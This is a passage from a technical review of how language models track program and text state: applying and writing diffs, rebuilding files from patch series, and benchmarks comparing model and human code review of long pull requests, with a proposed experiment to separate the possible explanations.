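Tracking a longer run of copies among six pointers would be the NC1-complete problem from the section on assignments. *CodeSense* samples functions from ordinary projects, and nothing in its design makes such runs likely. Its results therefore measure whether models understand what an alias is more than whether they can track one through many copies. A test of tracking would need code with many copies, equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and no single line that links the two pointers in question. Loop questions have a similar shortcut. Models were better at counting a loop's iterations than at finding the values of variables after the loop, and for `for i in range(100)` the count is written in the code.

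### What a model has computed before it answers

A correct answer doesn't show how much of the state a model tracked. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines this by probing CodeLlama-13B on stories about objects in boxes. A probe at the last token predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probe accuracy for the contents of all the boxes stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%.

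The model therefore seems to work out only the part of the state that it is asked about. If the same is true for code, a model that has just read `rotate.py` wouldn't have the final values of all three variables ready. It would work out the value of `spare` only when asked for it. A general request to review the file might never trigger that calculation, although the paper doesn't test this.

Reading computed values out of a model is also difficult. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applied probes to four frontier code models as they processed real Python functions. The models' own accuracy was 70% to 75%. The probes predicted a variable's final value much better than a random choice from the whole vocabulary, but only about as well as a random choice among the values visible in the prompt, which is right 31% of the time. Such a probe can't be used to determine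 whether the model computed the value or merely saw it.

### Applying and reversing one diff

Applying a diff is the simplest test of text state. Glukhov and colleagues used 1,000 real edits to test whether models could write the new file from the old file and the diff, recover the old file from the new file and the diff, and write the diff from the two files. Each edit changes one file, usually between 40 and 1,000 lines long. About half of the edits have a single hunk, and about a fifth change more than 24 lines.

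The 2025 tests used models that had no extended reasoning and always chose the most probable next token. An answer counted as correct only if the resulting file matched the expected file exactly, apart from blank lines. The table compares the unified format with search-replace, in which each edit quotes a piece of the old text and gives its replacement.

| Model | Unified: apply | Unified: reverse | Unified: write | Search-replace: apply | Search-replace: reverse | Search-replace: write |
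|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95% | 82% | 82% | 97% | 87% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 88% | 81% | 96% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 81% | 78% | 94% | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 34% | 72% | 95% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 41% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 37% | 2% | 50% | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84% | 87% | 23% | 92% | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58% | 65% | 6% | 75% | 71% | 28% |

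The strongest models could apply a single diff nearly every time. When weaker models failed, their output was often nearly correct. In a related test with a different prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched the correct file exactly for 59% of the edits, but on average its files shared 94% of their lines with the correct ones. A single miscopied line is enough to make an edit fail, as happened with CWM.

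In another variant, Glukhov and colleagues replaced the numbers in every hunk header with dots. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score for applying diffs changed by at most two percentage points, and the score for reversing them went up. These models must have placed hunks mainly by their text rather than by line numbers. Finding a unique match is an AC0 problem, so the test hardly required the offset formula for line numbers.

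The reversal scores need some caution because they can depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34%, which is surprisingly low because reversing a diff only means exchanging the plus and minus signs. The same model scored 81% with a system prompt that described the unified format but gave no example. GPT-4.1's score for applying diffs also depended on the prompt. It scored 92% with no description of the format and 81% with one, because the description led it to output a diff instead of the new file in more than a tenth of cases.

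### Writing diffs and getting the line numbers right

Nearly every model did worse at writing a unified diff than at applying one. To write a header such as `@@ -412,7 +415,9 @@`, a model needs the starting line, the shift from earlier hunks and the hunk's two line counts. The input lines usually aren't numbered, so the model has to count hundreds of line breaks to find the starting line. It also has to give the two line counts before it has written the hunk.

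Glukhov and colleagues also note that writing a header before its hunk is hard. Their scoring ignores the header's numbers unless the hunk's placement is ambiguous, so the scores for writing diffs are higher than they would be under strict rules. Even so, replacing the numbers with dots lowered GPT-4.1's score from 81% to 69% and GPT-4o's from 41% to 30%, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better without the numbers. One possible reason for the drops is that the numbers help a model write its hunks in file order, even when they are wrong.

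*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, tested formats by whether the resulting code worked. It used 210 tasks collected from real test failures that engineers had fixed. A model received the file to change and instructions derived from the engineer's fix, then wrote a patch in one attempt without tools. A task counted as solved if the failing test then passed. A third of the tasks needed fewer than 10 changed lines, a third 10 to 40, and a third more than 40.

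Besides the two formats in the table, they tried a line diff, which lists only the added and deleted lines with their line numbers. The models were the public Llama-405B and a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had fine-tuned to write search-replace patches.

| Model and instructions | Unified diff | Line diff | Search-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-405B, brief | 26% | 20% | 42% |
| Llama-405B, detailed | 30% | 26% | 53% |
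| Fine-tuned 70B, brief | 16% | 16% | 43% |
| Fine-tuned 70B, detailed | 23% | 22% | 51% |

With detailed instructions, Llama-405B solved about 48 more tasks with search-replace than with unified diffs. The model, files and instructions were the same, so the difference must come from the format. Special training could explain why the fine-tuned model did better with search-replace, but Llama-405B had no such training.

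Maddila and colleagues report that models writing unified diffs sometimes produced line numbers that didn't exist in the file. Line diffs worked for patches of two or three lines, but models got the numbers wrong when a patch was larger or had several hunks. They also suggest that the plus and minus signs in front of every line make a diff look unlike the plain code that models are mostly trained on. A unified diff has both problems, so the gap of 23 percentage points isn't all due to line numbers.

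Search-replace isn't the best choice for every model. Glukhov and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Aider, a coding tool, which got better results from GPT-4 Turbo after switching from search-replace to unified diffs. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on its own patch format, and when the model wasn't given a description of the unified format, it used OpenAI's format for more than half of the edits, so the format used in training matters. Search-replace also has a weakness when text repeats. In the settings file with two identical pairs of `timeout` and `retries` lines, a search for those two lines would match twice. But a tool that requires a unique match can reject the edit, whereas patch changed the wrong section without a warning.

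Counting line breaks and adding up earlier shifts are both in TC0, yet large models get these numbers wrong. As with parity, a given model hasn't necessarily learned to solve a problem just because the problem is in TC0. An ordinary program can count the lines and fill in the headers exactly, so the model only needs to write the text of the edit.

### Rebuilding a file from many diffs

Keiblinger tested the harder problem of applying a series of diffs. In his 2025 benchmark, Diff-Inflate-Bench, a model receives every change to a file since it was empty and has to write the final version. The files come from tinygrad, a machine-learning library with dense and unusual code. He tested GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each at its lowest reasoning setting.

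Accuracy fell as the number of diffs grew, though less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for the other models. Accuracy fell more slowly for other projects. Keiblinger suspects that models can guess the final state of more conventional code by choosing what looks plausible, without tracking the edits.

The measurements are rough. With 48 samples, scores near 50% have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. GPT-5-Codex, one of the models tested, was also the only judge of whether each file was functionally equivalent to the correct one. Keiblinger looked through the answers for obvious defects such as missing endings but does not report comparing GPT-5-Codex's verdicts with those of human judges.

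He then removed the context lines, and accuracy collapsed for all four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small example shows why context helps so much. Suppose a file contains these lines:

```
load()
check()
save()
```

Two patches without context then change it:

```
@@ -0,0 +1 @@
+import os
```

```
@@ -3,0 +4 @@
+log()
```

The second patch adds `log()` after line 3. The first patch has moved every line down by one, so line 3 is now `check()`, and `log()` belongs between `check()` and `save()`. Someone who goes by the original numbering would put it after `save()`. With one line of context on each side, the second patch would be:

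```
@@ -3,2 +3,3 @@
 check()
+log()
 save()
```

With context lines, the model can find the position of an edit without arithmetic. These lines are state reveals for text, because each diff repeats part of the file as it was at that moment. Keiblinger points out that a transformer could learn to find the latest diff that shows each region of the file and copy the lines that diff didn't delete. This shortcut is much like looking up the last write to a variable. Without context lines, the model has to keep track of line numbers across the series of diffs.

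The collapse is good evidence that models depend on these reveals, but weaker evidence of a limit on depth. With context, the shortcut needs only lookups. Without context, the theory doesn't settle whether depth is the limit, because the exact difficulty of following a line through many patches is still unknown. Keiblinger also calls diffs without context potentially harsh, because placement then depends entirely on line numbers, and so also tested diffs with one line of context.

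### Why these tests don't isolate a forward pass

Even at the lowest reasoning setting, a model gets many forward passes when the answer is a whole file, one for every token. After writing new line 59, the model doesn't have to compute the position of line 60 from the beginning, because it can find the old line that matches the one it just copied and continue from there, unless a hunk intervenes. The output works like a chain of thought. Keiblinger acknowledges that it may help to break up the problem, and that with enough explicit reasoning a model could write down all the state it needs.

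A test of a single forward pass needs a one-token answer, given immediately with hidden reasoning switched off. For text, the question could be which of ten labelled lines ends up as line 100 after a series of patches. For run-time state, it could be what the final value of a variable is, or whether a write through one pointer changes the value read through another. The yes/no questions in *CodeSense* have roughly this form for models that don't reason first, but they don't require long chains of steps.

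Even then, a drop in accuracy with length could come from copying errors, unfamiliar formats or too little training. A useful control would compare swaps of four and five variables in programs of the same length and layout, much as Merrill and colleagues compared groups of equal size. For released models, StateBench comes closest to this comparison, but the frontier models it tests reason before they answer.

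## Studies of automated and human review of long diffs

A code reviewer's job is to find what is wrong with a change, which doesn't usually require giving a variable's final value or writing out a patched file, as the models in the last section did. Several studies from 2026 test how well language models review pull requests, which are sets of changes a programmer submits for review before they are merged into the main code. Review quality seems to fall as changes get larger, for both models and people, but no study has shown that losing track of state is the reason.

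Most of these studies use precision, recall and F1 as scores. Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that match a real issue, and recall is the share of real issues that the comments cover. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

### Short synthetic bugs and long real changes

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report the steepest drop. They compared five models on 150 diffs and conclude that diff size is the main predictor of review quality. These are the results for their best model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

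| Lines in the diff | Number of diffs | F1 | Where the diffs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 | All synthetic |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 | 8 synthetic, 2 real |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 | All real |
| Over 150 | 14 | 0.043 | All real |

The last column follows from how Kumar and colleagues built the test. They made 100 diffs, none longer than 40 lines, by putting a known bug, such as an off-by-one error, into one of eight short code templates. The other 50 are real bug fixes from projects such as React and Flask, chosen to have at least 20 lines. Nearly all the short diffs are synthetic and all the long ones are real, so the large drop between the second and third rows may have little to do with length. Only the last two rows compare real changes of different lengths. They differ little, and the longest group has just 14 diffs.

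The labels for the real diffs are also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues extracted them automatically, treating every hunk that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. Long fixes often include renaming and tidying, which this method also counts as bugs. The paper's totals imply nearly five labels per real diff, while Claude Haiku wrote two comments on average, so even perfect comments would have covered less than half of the labels. The paper also doesn't describe reversing the fixes before showing them to the models. If the models received the fixes as submitted, they were looking for bugs in already repaired code.

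The same model had an F1 of 0.066 on the automatically labelled pull requests but 0.364 on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and a list of issues curated by people. The projects and the judge also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But using real pull requests evidently isn't enough to bring this model's score close to zero.

Raj is affiliated with VibeOps, which makes an automated review tool, and all the models ran with that tool's prompt. This is another reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

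### More issues but hardly any more comments

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 real pull requests from 12 Python projects, with no synthetic code. Half of the pull requests needed changes, and human annotators checked the list of changes for each.

For one of the best combinations, a tool called PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, they broke down the scores by the number of required changes. Recall fell from 38% to 9%, while precision stayed between 30% and 44%. The published scores are exact enough to work out how many comments the tool wrote and how many issues it found:

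| Required changes | Pull requests | Recall | Comments per pull request | Issues found per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 139 | 24% | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 56 | 16% | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 17 | 12% | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 5 or more (average 7.7) | 22 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.68 |

The tool found slightly more issues in pull requests that had more of them, but recall fell because it wrote about one and a half comments per pull request regardless of the number of issues. In the last row, even perfect comments would have given a recall of only 20%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that review tools can't deal comprehensively with complex pull requests. That is true of this tool, but the reason could simply be that it writes short reviews.

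The number of required changes also isn't a measure of length, because a short diff can have more problems than a long one. Zeng and colleagues left out pull requests with more than ten commits, so the benchmark can't show what happens on the very largest changes.

### Less of the diff, more of the surroundings

Deepak Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests and tested eight models on 100 of them. The issues to find were the ones that human reviewers had raised at the time. Given the diff and a short summary of it, the models found between 21% and 31% of these issues. (The paper's abstract puts the lower end at 15%, but no model in its results scored that low.)

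The models often received only part of the diff. The program that prepared the prompts included at most four files and about 1,200 tokens of changes, while the median pull request in the collection changes six files. Some of the missed issues were probably in files left out of the prompt, so the models couldn't have found them. The cap also means the benchmark doesn't test long diffs.

Deepak Kumar then added surrounding code to the prompt, followed by the outlines of related tests. The overall score, which rewards found issues and penalises invented ones, ended lower for all eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, for example, fell from 0.190 to 0.135 and then to 0.122. The paper says every model got worse at each step, but the two Mistral models' scores rose slightly after the second addition.

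The paper's explanation is diluted attention, meaning that the changed lines get less weight when the prompt contains more text. But the prompts grew only from 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so length alone is an unlikely cause, as the paper acknowledges. Another possible cause is that the extra code from the changed files always came from the version before the change. A model had to combine this old code with the diff to work out the new code, and it could easily criticise a line that the diff had replaced. Showing the new version instead would test this.

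### Following defects over several rounds

Real code reviews often take several rounds. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) presents MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 review tasks averaging 3.8 rounds each. In each round, the model receives the current diff and the discussion so far. It must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on MCR-Bench, with an F1 of 0.551. This is far above the scores on SWR-Bench, but the results aren't comparable because the earlier discussion in MCR-Bench may already mention the defects.

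Most models did worse in later rounds. Claude Haiku's F1 fell from 0.65 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 9 and 0.29 in round 10, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.60 in both round 2 and round 9. The round 10 scores mean little because four of the seven models scored exactly 0.3333, which suggests that very few tasks reached that round. Pull requests that need nine rounds are probably also harder than those that need two, so the longer history may not be the cause of the decline.

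"State" in MCR-Bench means the status of a defect, not the value of a variable. When a model correctly identified a defect, it gave the right status 44% to 80% of the time. The most common mistake was reporting a resolved defect as new.

Zheng and colleagues also had four programmers sort the models' errors by cause. The programmers attributed 25% of the missed defects to forgetting an unresolved problem from an earlier round, and 23% to missing a long-range dependency, such as the effect of a change on another file. Of the four benchmarks' results, the second figure is the closest to evidence that long dependency chains cause errors. But a dependency between two files can be a single step, and the programmers inferred the causes by reading the errors. Nobody varied the length of a chain to see whether the errors changed.

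### Which issues models miss

Models do better on issues that concern how the program behaves than on most others, which suggests that losing track of variables is not their main problem. In MCR-Bench, the models found on average 50% of logic defects and 50% of defects in handling variables and resources, but 43% of problems with names, comments and other text. The gap is wider in SWR-Bench, where PR-Review found 55% of the required changes to logic and 13% of those to text.

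This comparison is rough, because reviewers disagree more about names and comments than about bugs, and finding a "logic" problem may not require tracking values. Still, many of the issues that models miss could be found without tracking any values. Deepak Kumar's classification also suggests this, since the issue is visible in the changed lines in about two thirds of his 350 pull requests. Perfect state tracking might therefore improve a model's results on these benchmarks only a little.

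### Human reviewers and large changes

The evidence on people is older and mostly peer-reviewed. In an experiment reported in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones. They were more effective on the small change. Participants with a larger working memory tended to find more delocalized defects, which a reader can recognise only by combining separate parts of the code. An example is a value set in one function and misused in another.

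That is the best evidence that large changes are hard for people partly because of distant connections. It is a correlation, though, and the larger changes differed from the small one in more than length.

*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, a 2023 study, cites this result along with an earlier one by dos Santos and Nunes, who found that larger patches did worse on every measure of review effectiveness they used. Some other research that seems to support small changes did not measure effectiveness. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) points out that a well-known finding that shorter pull requests are "reviewed" faster is based on how long they stayed open. A quick approval may mean the code was easy to check or that nobody checked it.

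In the experiment from *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed code with bugs in different files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports that they were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Neither the length of the change nor missing context can explain this difference. People probably get tired or use up their attention on the first files.

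Rahman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file received any comment fell by about 8.7%, so ten extra files corresponded to odds about 60% lower. Files further down the list were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix later. 57% of files in first place needed one, compared with 62% of files in thirtieth place.

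Pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and very small ones did worse. Files with more comments were no safer than others. These are correlations in project histories, and the bug measure is blunt, since it flags more than half of all first files as buggy. Still, the results suggest that quality doesn't simply decline as pull requests get larger, and that counting comments is a poor way to measure it.

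Missing context affects human reviewers too. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes earlier studies in which reviewers asked about the code that a change connects to, and in which modules had more defects after release when their reviewers lacked expertise in them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved commits. Low model scores should therefore be compared with human scores on the same pull requests, but SWE-PRBench has no human scores.

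### Why people aren't like a single forward pass

Working memory holds only about four items, so most people would struggle to follow five variables through a long run of swaps in their heads. A reviewer can instead write the values down, go back to an earlier line, look up a definition or run the program. Each of these lets the reviewer work in many small steps, and notes serve much the same purpose as a model's chain of thought.

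Eye-tracking research supports the idea that rereading helps. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments in which reviewers often read all the code once before examining individual lines. Reviewers who spent too little time on the first reading took longer to find the defects.

The bound on a single forward pass therefore doesn't apply to human reviewers, and their trouble with long diffs isn't evidence for it. The benchmarks can't show what one forward pass can do either, because several of the models tested write out their reasoning before they comment.

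### An experiment to separate the explanations

Four explanations fit the decline. A longer diff has more places where a bug can be, may depend on more code that the reviewer doesn't have, and contains more text to distract the reviewer. The effect of a line may also depend on a longer chain of earlier lines. These four factors tend to increase together in real pull requests, so sorting more pull requests by size won't separate their effects.

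A better test would keep the length of the diff fixed and vary only the number of swaps a reviewer has to track. Suppose every diff adds 200 swaps and then a line that erases whatever `a` refers to. There are ten variables in two groups of five, and no swap mixes the groups, so only the swaps in `a`'s group matter. There could be 10 of these in one version, 50 in another and 190 in a third, with the rest of the swaps in the other group. All versions would look alike and have one line where the damage can happen.

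Each safe diff would have a dangerous counterpart that differs by one swap, so guessing would be right half the time. An alias version could use ten names for ten lists and end by appending to one of them. Reviewers would then say whether a particular list changes.

The other explanations need their own variations:

| Explanation | What to vary while the rest stays fixed | What should happen if it is right |
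|---|---|---|
| More places to look | The number of independent blocks that might contain a bug | Reviewers miss more bugs, but not when someone points to the right block |
| Missing context | Whether the reviewer receives the definitions that the diff relies on | Scores rise when the definitions are there, even for short diffs |
| Diluted attention | The amount of irrelevant text around a short chain | Scores fall although the chain stays short |
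| Long dependency chains | The number of relevant swaps or alias changes among 200 lines | Scores fall although the length stays the same |

The last row would be more convincing with one more comparison, because more relevant swaps also mean more lines that a model can misread. If the loss came from the chain as a whole, a comment giving each variable's correct value just before the final line should remove it. The control from the last section, which swaps four variables instead of five, would also help.

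The experiment should also give models three ways to answer: immediately in one word, after written reasoning, and with permission to run the code. If long chains hurt only the immediate answers, a limit on depth is a plausible cause. If they hurt answers with written reasoning too, copying mistakes like those of the code world model in the last section are a more likely cause. If running the code doesn't help either, the models probably aren't checking the right thing.

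### What helps

Splitting large changes is the usual advice, and Kumar and colleagues call it the most promising remedy for models, but they didn't test it. In a test on people, di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review a refactoring and a new feature in a small Java game. Half received both changes in one pull request, and half received them in two. The second group reported fewer false problems and looked up more of the surrounding code, but didn't find more defects. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

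di Biase and colleagues also cite a study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks after a program had separated unrelated changes. Splitting seems most useful when the parts really are independent. If a value passes through 100 swaps, putting 50 of them in each of two pull requests leaves the chain as long as it was, and makes it harder to see.

The evidence that merging several reviews helps is stronger for models. Zeng and colleagues ran the same tool ten times on each pull request and had the model combine the results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 14% to 30% and F1 from 15% to 22%. Most of the gain came from the first five runs. This fits the earlier table, because one run produces only a comment or two and different runs often find different issues.

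Kumar and colleagues report the opposite for combining two models, with F1 falling from 0.365 to 0.333 at best. They also report lower recall, even though the combined set keeps every comment from both models and so must cover at least as many issues as either model alone. Either they miscalculated recall or they scored the combined set by different rules.

Giving the reviewer tools has helped little. In *SWR-Bench*, an agent that could explore the whole project averaged an F1 of 12.6% across two models, compared with 11.7% for the same models with a simple prompt. Adding warnings from a static analyser made results much worse, with an average of six false alarms per pull request. Training models to reason before answering often helped. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 9% to 16%, though a smaller one got worse because of formatting errors.

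Checklists are a low-effort option for human reviewers. A University of Zurich study by Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves with 70 participants found that they can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons.

None of the four benchmarks has results on how much reviews improve when the reviewer runs the tests or prints intermediate values. If state tracking were the problem, these remedies would help most, because printed values let a reader check each step separately. The closest evidence is the experiment by Kraus and colleagues with value-change comments, but their programs contained no bugs, so the benefit for code review remains untested.
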